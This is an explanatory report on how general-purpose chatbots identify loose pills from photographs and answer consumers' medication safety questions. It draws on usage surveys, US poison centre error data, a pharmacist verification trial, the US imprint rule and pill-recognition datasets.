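# How General-Purpose Chatbots Identify Medicines and Answer Consumers' Medication Safety Questions

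## What people ask chatbots about medicines and how an answer is produced

General-purpose chatbots are conversational AI products, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, that companies sell for any use and have not built as medical devices. People ask them questions about medicines that they might otherwise ask a pharmacist. For example, someone who finds a loose white tablet in a parent's bathroom cabinet might send a chatbot a photograph of it and ask, "What is this?" Within seconds, the chatbot replies with the name of a drug, a strength and a paragraph on its uses. Whether the reply is right depends on how well the photograph shows the imprint (the letters, numbers or logo on a tablet or capsule), whether the chatbot reads it correctly, and where the facts about the drug come from.

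Pill identification means naming the active ingredient and strength of a loose tablet or capsule. Medication safety questions are about interactions, doses, missed doses, side effects, or starting or stopping a medicine. Both often come up in the same conversation, because a person who has just learned a tablet's name may well ask next whether it is safe to take.

### The kinds of request

| Request | Typical wording | What a correct answer contains |
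|---|---|---|
| Identify a pill | "What is this?" | Active ingredient and strength; the imprint as the system read it, so that the person can compare it with the tablet; no name at all if the imprint is illegible or fits several products |
| Read a package or label | "How many of these do I take?" | Drug, strength and directions exactly as printed; a note of anything the photo cuts off or blurs |
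| Check an interaction | "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | Whether the combination is dangerous, what it does in the body, what to do instead, and a question about other medicines and illnesses |
| Ask about a dose or missed dose | "I forgot last night's. Do I take two?" | The rule for that drug and formulation, the daily maximum, and any adjustment for age, weight or kidney function |
| Ask about stopping | "Can I just stop my sertraline?" | Whether sudden stopping is risky, whether the dose should come down in steps, and whom to speak to first |
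| Report a possible overdose | "My son swallowed some of these" | An immediate referral, then the details to have ready: product, amount, time, age and weight |

A referral directs the person to a pharmacist, prescriber, poison centre or emergency service and states how urgent the matter is. For a possible overdose, the referral has to come first. After taking a dangerous amount of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), a person can feel fairly well for most of a day while the liver injury develops. So advice to wait for symptoms would be a severe error, meaning a wrong answer that could lead to serious injury or death if followed.

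The right advice about a missed dose depends on the medicine. For many once-daily medicines, the usual advice is to take the forgotten tablet on remembering it, unless the next one is nearly due, and never to double up. Contraceptive pills have their own time windows, and people with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, so the general rule misleads in both cases. The right answer about stopping a medicine depends on why the person wants to stop. Chad Shaffer, a physician, told SingleCare, a prescription-discount company, about a patient who gave up the diabetes drug metformin after asking an AI tool about side effects. Even an accurate list of side effects could have led to that decision. The patient had no side effects, only a fear of long-term harm, and resumed the drug after talking it over.

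A chatbot's answer can contain no false statements and still be harmful because it lacks a warning or fails to ask a question. Users make such omissions more likely when they leave out relevant context. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of a dataset of 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, found that people may do this without meaning to. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) found that one in seven conversations about symptoms or existing conditions concerned somebody else, such as a child, a parent or a partner. If a user asks about a dose without saying that the tablet is for a four-year-old, the chatbot may give the adult dose, which correctly answers the question as typed but is dangerous for the child.

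### How many people ask

About a third of American adults use chatbots for health. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year. In a second KFF (2026) poll in May, 29% said they used chatbots for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reported that 34% used chatbots for health, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June.

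An earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, found that only 22% of US adults get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. The June figure is broader because it includes anyone who ever uses chatbots for any of eight listed purposes, so the gap should not be read as twelve points of growth in eight months.

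Neither KFF nor Pew asked about medicines by name. The closest item in the June survey was information about treatments, which 22% of all adults had sought, or 44% of chatbot users in the detailed tables from Pew Research Center (2026). For medicines themselves the figures come from less neutral sources and scatter widely:

- Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care*, from a digital-health investment firm, surveyed 8,000 adults in December 2025. Of the 32% who had ever used a chatbot for health information, 55% had asked about prescription drugs or side effects, which makes about 18% of all adults.
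- Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) put the share who had asked about side effects or dosage at 26%. That poll counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI tools.
- Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, reported a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 46% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days had asked about medication side effects.
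- YouGov found only 12% among people who had used AI for health in the past three months.

Gallup's figure of 46% of recent users is hard to convert into a share of all adults. The West Health-Gallup data page gives 18% of respondents for the same item, which would make recent users 39% of adults. But Raynes and Maese report that only 25% of adults have used AI for health information at all. People may remember more of their uses when shown a list of specific topics than when asked a general question. A reasonable estimate is that roughly one adult in five has asked an AI tool about a medicine, though the true share could be considerably higher or lower.

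SingleCare's own survey of 1,000 adults, held in March 2026, gives a far higher figure of 46%. It is also the most detailed. Of those users, 51% had looked up what a medicine is for, 44% side effects or dosage, and 34% interactions. However, it is unclear which respondents each percentage covers. Nearly a quarter of the people who had supposedly asked about medicines ticked none of the listed purposes, and the headline figure of 49% for people who changed how they took a medicine is higher than the figure for five of the seven age groups. The survey is therefore a safer guide to the order of topics than to how common each one is. Rock Health reports a lower rate of changed behaviour, with 18% of its AI users having adjusted their medications after a chatbot conversation.

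Chat logs don't depend on people's memory of what they asked. Costa-Gomes and colleagues at Microsoft classified over 500,000 health conversations with the consumer version of Copilot from January 2026. Three of their topic groups cover medicines: how treatments and medications work (18.8% of the general-information category, which made up 40.7% of conversations), questions about medications and supplements (18.5% of the condition category, which made up 8.0%), and medication safety, side effects and interactions (6.8% of the symptom category, which made up 10.9%). Together, these groups account for just under 10% of health conversations. The true share for medicines could be lower because the two larger groups also include other treatments, but smaller topics that the researchers did not list would raise it.

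A tenth of the total is still a very large number. HIT Consultant reported that Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing, handle over 50 million health questions a day. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT. The company also stressed that seven in ten US health conversations happen outside clinic hours, which it defined as 8am to 5pm. If weekends count as closed, 73% of the hours in a week fall outside clinic hours, so this figure doesn't show that people turn to ChatGPT because clinics are closed. It does mean that a chatbot will often be answering when the local pharmacy is shut. None of these sources reports how many people send photographs of pills.

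### The services people used before

Most people still go to sources other than chatbots first. In KFF's March poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 68% from a search engine. SingleCare's respondents named professionals as their top source for medication questions (40%), ahead of health websites (26%) and AI (15%). *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports an older survey of 297 online crowd workers, in which 60% had looked for medication advice online and 21% had used a chatbot for any kind of health information.

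A pharmacist can examine the tablet, check the dispensing record and ask what else the person takes. Poison centres give advice by telephone. Their staff, who in the United States are mostly nurses and pharmacists trained in toxicology, use the substance, amount and time to work out whether the caller can stay at home. The centres also record these cases, and much of what researchers know about medication mistakes comes from those records. Pill identifier websites list the products that match the imprint, colour and shape the user enters. The leaflet in the box gives the manufacturer's approved information about doses, interactions and missed tablets, but it is written for everyone who takes the drug and doesn't help someone who has a tablet without its box.

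### From photograph to text

A chatbot that accepts pictures runs on a multimodal model, an AI model that takes both images and text as input. The app first combines the photograph, the typed question, the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions, which the user doesn't see. Many systems then shrink large images to save computation, which can make the characters on a pill harder to read. For example, if a tablet spans 200 pixels in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, it spans only 50 after the photograph is reduced to 1,000 pixels wide. A character one-fifth as wide as the tablet is then 10 pixels wide, which may not be enough to tell a 3 from an 8.

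Next the model divides the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its edges, colours and textures, and then, after further processing, its relation to the squares around it. The question goes through a similar conversion, in fragments of words called tokens. The model now has one long sequence of numbers, part picture and part text, and from it calculates a probability for every token that could begin the reply. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

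P(answer | image, question) = P(t₁ | image, question) × P(t₂ | image, question, t₁) × P(t₃ | image, question, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Nothing in this procedure compares the photograph with a catalogue of real tablets. Each new token also depends on those before it, so once the name of a drug is in the reply, the uses, doses and warnings that follow tend to fit that name. If the name is wrong, the rest can be a fluent and accurate description of some other medicine. Many recent models generate a stretch of working before the visible reply, and some can enlarge part of the image during it, which gives the system a chance to correct a first reading.

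### Memory, web search and database lookup

The facts in the reply can come from three places. The first is what people loosely call the model's memory, which is the patterns that training on huge amounts of text has left in the model's numerical settings. This memory has no separate entry for each drug. It tends to be strong on medicines that many texts discuss and weaker on rare products, and it doesn't include changes made after training ended, such as a new safety warning.

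In a web search, the model generates a search query, the software adds the text of the resulting pages to the sequence, and the model draws on that text in its reply. This brings in current information from whatever pages the search returns. In a database lookup, the system retrieves a maintained drug record and answers from it. One possible source is DailyMed, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of drug labels.

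Suppose a tablet carries the made-up imprint A 15 and the model reads it as A 16. If the model answers from memory, it may name any drug that seems to fit a small white tablet with those characters. A web search will return pages about A 16, and a database lookup will return a complete, up-to-date record for A 16, which is the wrong medicine. Using a better source doesn't correct the misreading. Unlike memory, though, a lookup returns an empty result if no product bears the imprint A 16. The developer can set the system to respond to an empty result with abstention, which means declining to give an identification because the answer is not reliable enough.

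Users often can't tell which of the three an answer came from, because the prose sounds equally confident in every case. The software may search for one question and not for the next, and SingleCare warned that some queries trigger no live search. Links are a clue, but a reply can take one sentence from a linked page and the next from memory. If asked where it got the information, the chatbot generates an explanation that may not match what the software did. Search engines add to the confusion by placing AI summaries above ordinary results. In the Gallup survey, 55% of recent users had got health information from AI inside a web search, and 61% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

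### The health products of 2026

In 2026 chatbot makers also began to let their products use people's own medical data in answers. In January OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced a separate area of ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. The company described it as support for medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Microsoft introduced Copilot Health in March. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported that OpenAI opened its product, renamed Health in ChatGPT, to US users generally in July. The product connects to Apple Health and to hospital records in the Epic and Oracle Health systems, and with permission it can use a person's medications, lab results and recent visits in a reply.

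OpenAI initially kept all this in a separate area. More than 70% of early testers kept having health conversations in the main chat, so the July version makes connected data available there.

A chatbot connected to a user's medical record could take account of a second medicine or poor kidney function that the user forgot to mention. OpenAI's January report describes Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, for whom ChatGPT flagged kidney risks and interactions in a medication list, but this is an anecdote chosen by the company, with no comparison group. Records show what a doctor prescribed, which may differ from what the patient takes, and they often omit painkillers and supplements bought at a supermarket. A medication list can also help narrow down what a loose tablet might be, provided that the tablet belongs to the person whose record it is.

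## How consumers and pharmacists mistake one medicine for another

The *2022 Annual Report of the National Poison Data System* (Gummin, Mowry and colleagues, 2023) counted 28,071 cases in which someone accidentally took another person's medicine or a carer gave it to them and, in a separate category, 49,877 cases in which someone took or gave the wrong medicine. Pill identification could help prevent some of these mistakes, but the two categories together make up less than a quarter of the medication errors that people report to US poison centres. Most of the rest concern how much of a medicine someone took, or when.

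### Errors reported to poison centres

The 55 US poison centres send their records to a shared database, the National Poison Data System. In this database, a therapeutic error is an unintentional departure from the proper treatment, such as taking the wrong dose or giving a medicine to the wrong person. *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting...* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026) reports 361,402 therapeutic errors in 2024, including 46 deaths, or about one death for every 7,900 reported errors.

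The count has risen by a third since 2013, when it was 272,623 (Mowry, Spyker and colleagues, 2015, *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers*). Over the same period, human exposures to poisons of all kinds fell slightly, from 2.19 million to the 2.09 million given in National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*.

The table below compares the 2022 figures from Gummin and colleagues with those from Nuguri and colleagues for errors that put people in hospital. Poison centre staff can record more than one kind of error for a case, so the categories overlap slightly.

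| What went wrong | Cases in 2022 | Share of reported errors, 2022 | Share of errors leading to hospital admission, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took or gave a medicine twice | 102,145 | 30.8% | 13.9% |
| Other incorrect dose | 54,386 | 16.4% | 23.6% |
| Wrong medicine | 49,877 | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Doses too close together | 36,742 | 11.1% | below 8.2% |
| Someone else's medicine | 28,071 | 8.5% | 11.2% |
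| Error by a health professional | 6,204 | 1.9% | 8.2% |

The mix of mistakes barely changed between 2013 and 2022. As a share of all error labels, double dosing rose from 28.2% to 29.2%, wrong medicine fell from 16.2% to 14.2%, and someone else's medicine stayed at 8.0%. Mowry and colleagues calculated the 2013 percentages this way, but the later report divides by the number of cases, so its own percentages aren't quite comparable with theirs.

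People who take a dose twice usually know what the medicine is, but they need to know whether the extra dose is dangerous and whether to skip the next one. Double dosing is especially common with children's medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The American Pharmacists Association's *ADHD med errors for children happen more often than they should* describes 124,383 medication errors among people under 20 between 2000 and 2021, of which 53.9% were double doses and 13.4% involved someone else's medicine. Drug Topics (2026) reported that patients using GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss, many of which are weekly injections, had injected daily or had started on the full dose instead of building up to it. A chatbot could identify any of these products correctly without correcting the mistake.

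Medication errors in young children often involve liquids. Children aged five and under accounted for 63% of tenfold dosing errors in 2022 and 66% of errors with dosing cups, so a parent is more likely to need help measuring a dose in millilitres than identifying a pill by its imprint.

Poison centres only hear about mistakes that somebody notices. A double dose is fairly easy to notice, because the evening compartment of the pill box is empty at lunchtime, but someone can take a plausible-looking wrong tablet every morning for weeks without realising it. The database therefore probably understates wrong-medicine errors relative to double doses, by an unknown amount. Outcome data are also incomplete, because in 2022 the centres made follow-up contact in only 44% of human exposure cases.

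### Errors that lead to hospital

Most reported errors do little harm. To study the more harmful ones, Nuguri and colleagues took every unintentional medication error in the database from 2000 to 2024 that happened outside a healthcare facility and led to admission to a hospital ward or critical care unit, excluding psychiatric admissions. Nursing homes and assisted living count as outside a healthcare facility, so staff made some of the errors.

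They found 115,071 admissions, 96% of them after an error in a residence, and 39% of the patients went to critical care. Heart and blood pressure drugs accounted for the most admissions (24.7%), followed by painkillers (18.2%) and antidepressants (11.3%). Of the 745 deaths, 305 involved painkillers and 226 involved heart and blood pressure drugs. Reviewers judged that the error had at least contributed to 434 of the deaths, but its contribution to the other 311 was unknown.

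The rate of admission almost tripled, from 7.06 per million people in 2000 to 20.97 in 2024. The 2024 rate amounts to about 7,000 admissions a year, or about 2% of reported errors. Americans also take more prescription medicines than they did in 2000, and a rate per million people doesn't adjust for that, so the increase doesn't measure how much more careless they have become. About three-quarters of the increase was in admissions to ordinary wards. But errors with a serious medical outcome rose even faster than admissions, which suggests that hospitals weren't simply admitting milder cases.

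Adults over 69 had the highest rate, at 55.34 per million in 2024, and two in five of their cases involved more than one substance. Children under six were the exception to the upward trend, and their rate fell by 31% after 2011. Nuguri and colleagues link this fall to better dosing devices, a single strength of liquid paracetamol for children, and advice against cough and cold products for the youngest. Consistent with that explanation, the annual reports show that dosing cup errors fell by 44% and confusion over units of measure by 39% between 2013 and 2022.

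Taking the wrong medicine or someone else's medicine accounts for about 28% of the admissions, compared with about 23% of all errors reported in 2022. Double dosing accounts for 14% of admissions and 31% of reports. The comparison is rough because the periods differ. A plausible reason for the pattern is that someone who takes a second blood pressure tablet is already used to the drug, while someone with normal blood pressure who takes a spouse's tablet by mistake is not, and may not know which drug it was. Identifying the medicine is therefore more valuable than the share of these mix-ups among reported errors suggests.

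Health professionals made 1.9% of reported errors in 2022, but their errors accounted for 8.2% of admissions and 13.7% of deaths. A patient who gets the wrong medicine from a professional has little reason to doubt it and may take it for longer. Doctors are also most likely to trace the cause when a patient is admitted or dies, so better detection may explain part of the difference.

### Why people take the wrong tablet

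A generic medicine has the same active ingredient as the original brand, but each manufacturer chooses its own colour, shape and size. When a pharmacy changes supplier, the next refill can look different even though the drug and dose are the same.

People who recognise their tablets by sight can be confused when the tablets' appearance changes. For *Did I Take My Medication Today?*, Spassiani, Higgins and colleagues (2025) held focus groups and role-play sessions in Edinburgh with nine adults with intellectual disabilities and two support workers. The participants generally knew what their medicines were called and what they were for, but they found the names hard to remember or pronounce and relied on the look of the tablet and its box. One participant received a blue tablet some weeks and a white one in others, with no warning, and phoned the pharmacy to check. Another couldn't tell whether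 a new colour meant a different dose or a different drug. The study didn't measure how often people make mistakes, and eleven people would be too few to estimate that. It is good evidence of how the confusion arises, and older people with many prescriptions are probably susceptible to it too.

Patients can misidentify a medicine when its appearance changes. If a pharmacy switches suppliers and a patient's white blood pressure tablets become pink, the patient may skip them, thinking they are the wrong drug, or take them alongside leftover white ones and get a double dose. After several harmless changes, the patient may stop worrying about appearance and mistake a misfill (a container the pharmacy has filled with the wrong drug or strength) for another change of supplier.

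A person who asks a chatbot "Is this the same as my old tablet?" can't get a reliable answer from colour and shape, because tablets of the same medicine can look different and different medicines can look alike. The answer depends on the imprint and on the drug name and strength printed on the label.

People also confuse medicines with similar names. Hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. Celebrex is a painkiller for arthritis, and Celexa is an antidepressant. A person who mishears one of these names, or types it from memory, can read accurate advice about the wrong drug. Asking what the medicine is for will often expose the mistake. Poison centres don't categorise name confusion separately from other ways of taking the wrong medicine, so their data can't show how common it is.

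They do count a related problem, in which someone takes two products without realising that both contain the same ingredient. Paracetamol is a typical example, since it is sold alone and in many cold remedies. They counted 8,029 such cases in 2022, up from 4,913 in 2013, and Nuguri and colleagues found 29 deaths from this cause in the 25 years they studied.

Pill organisers show at a glance whether someone has taken today's dose, which helps with the most common error, and Nuguri and colleagues recommend them for older adults. But organisers separate tablets from their labels, and a person who fills a week's compartments in one sitting can repeat the same mix-up seven times. One of the Edinburgh participants helped a friend fill an electronic pill box because the friend was afraid of putting tablets in the wrong day, or two lots in the same day. Some pharmacies supply sealed weekly packs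 instead, but participants complained that the print was small and gave little information about the contents. When someone drops a tablet from an organiser or finds one left over, the imprint may be the only writing they have to identify it by.

### Identifying tablets by telephone

Poison centres took 408,711 requests to identify a drug in 2013, half of all their information calls. By 2022 the number had fallen 95%, to 20,141. Answering these requests is optional, and Gummin and colleagues note that some centres have stopped taking them from the public, so the fall doesn't show that fewer people find tablets they can't name. The number of questions about drug interactions barely changed, from 22,519 in 2013 to 22,574 in 2022.

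The records also show that poison centre staff couldn't identify the drug in 2,167 of 11,721 enquiries from the public in 2022 (18%), and in 13% of a much larger number in 2013. These were specialists with a large product database, talking to callers who could read out the markings. The figures count only failures to give any name, and don't measure how often staff gave a wrong one. They are still a useful comparison for a chatbot, because a system that names every tablet it is shown is either much better than the poison centres were or is guessing.

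### How often pharmacies make mistakes

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025) cites an estimate that 1.5% of prescriptions contain a dispensing error. The estimate comes from Campbell and colleagues' review of studies of US community pharmacies between 1993 and 2015, so it may not describe a pharmacy in 2026. Dispensing errors can also include mistakes on the label or in the quantity, so the rate of misfills would be lower.

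The average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. An error rate of 1.5% would mean about 18 errors a week.

When someone's refill looks different, the most likely explanation is that it came from a different manufacturer. A chatbot that always gives this explanation will usually be right, but it will also reassure people whose pharmacy gave them the wrong drug.

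Pharmacists do a final check to catch misfills, comparing the tablets in the bottle with the prescription. According to studies that Lester cites, they spend 30% to 48% of their working day on verification. Their attention fades because the work is repetitive.

### The University of Michigan trial

Lester and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether AI advice makes this check more accurate. They recruited licensed pharmacists through professional networks in Minnesota and Michigan between January and May 2023. Thirty completed the trial, half of whom worked in community pharmacies.

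Each pharmacist did 200 mock checks on a computer, 100 with AI help and 100 without, in random order. The screen showed a reference picture of the right medicine beside a photograph of the tablets in a bottle, and the pharmacist accepted or rejected the bottle. In each set of 100, 24 bottles were misfills.

The advice came from a specialised pill recognition system, not a chatbot. Fifteen pharmacists saw only check marks showing whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a bar chart of the probability the system assigned to each possible drug. The system was normally right 98.46% of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes. Its advice to accept or reject was right in 82 of 100 checks, because in three checks it misidentified the tablets but they were a misfill anyway, so "reject"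 was still correct.

The table gives the share of correct decisions. The unaided figures repeat because there was no advice to divide them by.

| Situation | No AI | AI without confidence | AI with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill, AI rightly advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfill, AI wrongly advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct fill, AI rightly advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
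| Correct fill, AI wrongly advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The pharmacists let through almost one in five misfills when working alone. Correct advice cut that share to 8.2% without the confidence display and 3.9% with it.

Lester concludes that showing pharmacists the AI's confidence protected them against bad advice to accept a misfill, but the evidence is very weak. The AI gave that advice on only two images, so each group of 15 pharmacists made 30 decisions. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions versus 23, which one pharmacist's two decisions could account for.

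There is much more evidence about false alarms, where each group made 240 decisions. Unaided, pharmacists rejected about 5% of correct bottles. When the AI wrongly told them to reject a correct bottle, they did so 19% of the time without the confidence display and 14% with it, even though a picture on the same screen showed the right answer.

Pharmacists who saw the confidence display also rejected more correct bottles. They rejected 5.9% of the correct bottles that the AI told them to accept, compared with 0.8% for pharmacists who saw only check marks. Lester suggests that the bar chart made them more cautious, and argues that an unnecessary second look is better than a patient going home with the wrong drug.

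Whether showing the AI's confidence is worthwhile depends on how rare misfills are. If 10 of every 1,000 bottles were misfills and the AI were always right, then at the trial's rates, pharmacists who saw only check marks would miss 0.8 misfills and wrongly reject 8 correct bottles. Those who also saw the AI's confidence would miss 0.4 and wrongly reject 58. The confidence display would catch one extra misfill in roughly every 2,300 bottles but cause over 100 extra needless checks. That may well be worthwhile for a blood thinner, and less obviously so for an antacid. The trial's overall scores don't show this because almost a quarter of its bottles were misfills.

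The mock task is also a poor guide to normal pharmacy work because it had so many misfills. Pharmacists who see a wrong bottle every four or five checks stay alert for the next one. In a real pharmacy, they might check dozens or hundreds of correctly filled bottles before a wrong one, and could miss more than they did here. But they can also open the bottle and turn a tablet over.

The pharmacists checked different sets of images with and without AI, so some of the improvement from 81.2% could be because the unaided misfills were harder to spot. The images within each set also came in a fixed order. The two AI groups were small, and the pharmacists who saw the confidence display were about seven years younger on average than those in the other group. Fewer of them worked in community pharmacies.

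The group with the confidence display was faster than the group without it in every situation. Both groups were slowest when the AI wrongly advised rejecting a correct bottle, taking 7.6 seconds with the display and 9.3 seconds without it, presumably because they were looking again at a bottle that had seemed fine to them.

The pharmacists' 81.2% score is not a suitable benchmark for chatbots, because the pharmacists already knew which drug should be in the bottle and only had to decide whether the photograph matched it. A chatbot that is sent a picture of a loose tablet has to identify it from among thousands of products, usually with no reference picture to check the answer against.

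## How a pill is identified from its markings and appearance

US law requires drug makers to mark almost every tablet and capsule so that the imprint, together with the size, shape and colour, identifies a single product. A person can therefore usually identify a loose tablet without AI by reading the imprint and looking it up. An AI system has to follow the same steps and can fail at any of them.

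### The identification procedure

1. Photograph the tablet alone on a plain background of a contrasting colour, once on each side, with a ruler beside it.
2. Read the imprint on both sides, including any logo.
3. Record the colour, shape, size and score line (the groove for breaking a tablet in half).
4. Search a maintained database for the imprint, and use the other features to narrow the results.
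5. Compare the tablet with a reference image of the product.
6. Check the result against the pharmacy label, or ask the pharmacy that dispensed the medicine.

The imprint is often the hardest part of a pill to photograph. Manufacturers print some codes in ink and press others into the surface. Pressed characters are the same colour as the tablet, so they are visible only by their shadows. A flash from directly above can remove those shadows, so light from one side works better. Ink rubs off with handling, and a split tablet may show only half the code.

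Some characters are easy to confuse, such as 0 and O, 5 and S, or 8 and B. A round tablet has no obvious right way up, so 66 can be read as 99 and M as W. A system can look up every plausible reading and check which ones belong to a product with the right colour and shape. If only one product matches, it is probably the tablet. If more than one matches, the system should decline to identify the tablet or ask for a better photograph.

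Markings on both sides of a pill can complicate identification. For a tablet with "M" on one side and "100" on the other, Wolters Kluwer's *Using the Drug Identification Module*, the instructions for a professional database, tells users to enter the two markings in separate boxes. A chatbot that receives a photograph of each side may treat them as different pills unless the user explains that they show the same one. Score lines can also split a word, so Canadian Pill Identifier's *pill identifier search tips* tells users to enter Percocet-Demi as "perc ocet de mi".

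Colour is a weak clue because people and databases name colours differently, and indoor lighting changes how they look. The Canadian site warns that the official description of a red tablet may be "brown", "pink" or "rose", so a search limited to "red" could exclude the right product. Size helps distinguish tablets that otherwise look alike, but a photograph without a ruler or coin gives no scale.

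When the imprint is illegible, Epocrates' *Pill Identifier*, a tool for clinicians, suggests searching by shape, colour and score line alone. A clinician can treat the results as candidates to investigate. For a consumer with a plain white round tablet, the list is too long to help much, and a chatbot that picks the most common drug on it is guessing.

Comparing the pill with a reference image can expose a misread imprint, for example if the database returns a pink capsule for a white tablet. Checking the pharmacy label catches other mistakes, because many US pharmacies print a description of the tablet on it. A mismatch is a reason to phone the pharmacy before taking the tablet. But a pharmacy can only confirm what it dispensed, so this check isn't available if nobody knows where the tablet came from.

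### The US imprint rule

Part 206 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Imprinting of Solid Oral Dosage Form Drug Products for Human Use* (2024), requires each tablet or capsule to carry a code that, "in conjunction with the product's size, shape, and color", identifies the active ingredients, the strength and the manufacturer or distributor. The requirement covers prescription, over-the-counter, biological and homeopathic medicines. The code can be a logo or symbol, although the rule encourages letters and numbers.

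Two products can lawfully share an imprint if they differ enough in colour, shape or size, because only the combination of all four has to be unique. A system that searches by imprint alone could therefore return the wrong drug even if it reads every character correctly.

The rule has several exemptions:

- products for clinical trials, and some products for studies comparing a generic with the original
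- medicines that a pharmacist makes up for an individual patient
- radioactive medicines
- products that are physically impossible to mark, for example because of their size or texture
- medicines that patients receive only in places such as hospitals and doctors' offices, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees.

Homeopathic products need only show who made them and that they are homeopathic. The rule doesn't cover dietary supplements, because US law regulates them as food. There was no imprint requirement before 1995, according to *Product Identification*, a history in the trade magazine *Tablets & Capsules*, so a very old tablet may have no code.

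A tablet without an imprint is often a vitamin, but it could also be a compounded medicine, a foreign prescription drug or an illicit product. A chatbot shouldn't reassure someone that an unmarked tablet is harmless.

### Practice in other countries

In the European Union, the identifying code is on the box, so it can't help someone who has thrown the box away. The rule published in EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's legal database, requires manufacturers to give each pack a unique identifier, from which a scanner can retrieve details including the medicine's name. Pharmacies scan the pack to verify it before dispensing, according to the European Medicines Agency's *New safety features for medicines sold in the EU*.

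Official product information must include a visual description, according to EMA's *Section 3*, a training presentation. World Health Organization guidance (2023) also advises manufacturers to describe a tablet's appearance, starting with its colour, shape and coating. *Assessment of the Quality of Saudi Patient Information Leaflets (PILs)* (2022) compared leaflets with the products themselves and found that inaccurate descriptions were common for tablets, especially those without a score line. Size was the feature leaflets gave least often.

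Some foreign tablets have no imprint. *Packaging and Labeling of Pharmaceutical Products Obtained from the Internet* (2011) describes Suhagra-100, a generic version of Viagra (sildenafil) that arrived from India. The tablets were scored but otherwise blank, and seemed to come from a legitimate manufacturer. A foreign tablet with an imprint can be more misleading, because a US database may list the same characters for an unrelated American product. Identifying a tablet therefore includes asking which country it came from.

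### Public databases and the end of Pillbox

The FDA keeps a database of the imprint, shape, size, colour, scoring and coating that drug companies report for their products. Pharmacy Times (2006) reported that the agency's drug information staff used it to answer more than 200 identification requests a month.

In 2009, the National Library of Medicine (NLM) launched Pillbox, a free public website where people could search for pills by appearance and see photographs of them. By October 2019 it held 33,255 products but only 8,781 pill images, according to MSK Library's *NLM's Pillbox and DailyMed Web Databases*. NLM closed it on 29 January 2021. According to Beautiful Public Data's *The Pillbox Database*, the Pillbox team said that its data suppliers had stopped providing data, which left the information increasingly out of date, and that much of it duplicated NLM's DailyMed.

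DailyMed hasn't replaced Pillbox. NLM added a search by appearance to DailyMed in 2009 (Nelson, *DailyMed Product Identification System*, 2009). But according to *NLM to Retire Pillbox on January 29, 2021* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2020), neither DailyMed nor MedlinePlus, NLM's consumer health site, provides pill identification. DailyMed has also stopped displaying pill photographs in its search results and drug pages because some of them didn't match the labels. A system that relied on those photographs for the fifth step could have confirmed a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

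The final Pillbox files are still available to download for research, but NLM warns against using them to identify pills. They are tempting to developers who want free data, but they lack products launched since 2020 and don't show which older products have changed.

Most of the remaining tools that consumers and clinicians use are commercial. A library guide from Hudson Valley Community College lists Medscape's identifier, which covers over 10,000 tablets and capsules, including supplements. The FDA's database already had more than 30,000 imprints in 2006, so an empty result from a smaller tool doesn't prove that the imprint was misread or that the tablet is fake.

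### Systems trained to recognise pills

NLM also tried to automate the task by holding a competition in 2016 with 7,000 images of 1,000 pill types. Of the images, 2,000 were reference pictures and 5,000 imitated consumers' photographs. The winning team's best model ranked the right pill first 53% of the time and in its top five 83% of the time. *Fast and accurate medication identification* (Larios Delgado, Usuyama and colleagues, 2019) reported 77% and 95% on the same measures, using the same collection of images.

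Part of that improvement came from an easier test. Larios Delgado and colleagues tested their model on new photographs of pills that were in its training data, while the winners tested theirs on pills that were not. The later model also had to distinguish between only 924 products. Its worst results were for white round tablets and for capsules, most of them with engraved imprints. These models are now outdated, but white tablets with engraved codes are still hard to photograph.

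Most early collections of pill images showed one pill at a time in good conditions. *A dataset of medication images with instance segmentation masks* (Chu, Hirani and colleagues, 2026) presents MEDISEG, a set of 8,262 iPhone pictures of 32 pill types, meant to be closer to real use. Many pictures show several pills in a pill organiser, with shadows, reflections and overlaps, and some of the pill types are small white tablets that look almost identical. The researchers trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detection models, on these pictures. The best score for finding and naming each pill was 99.5% with three pill types and 80.1% with all 32.

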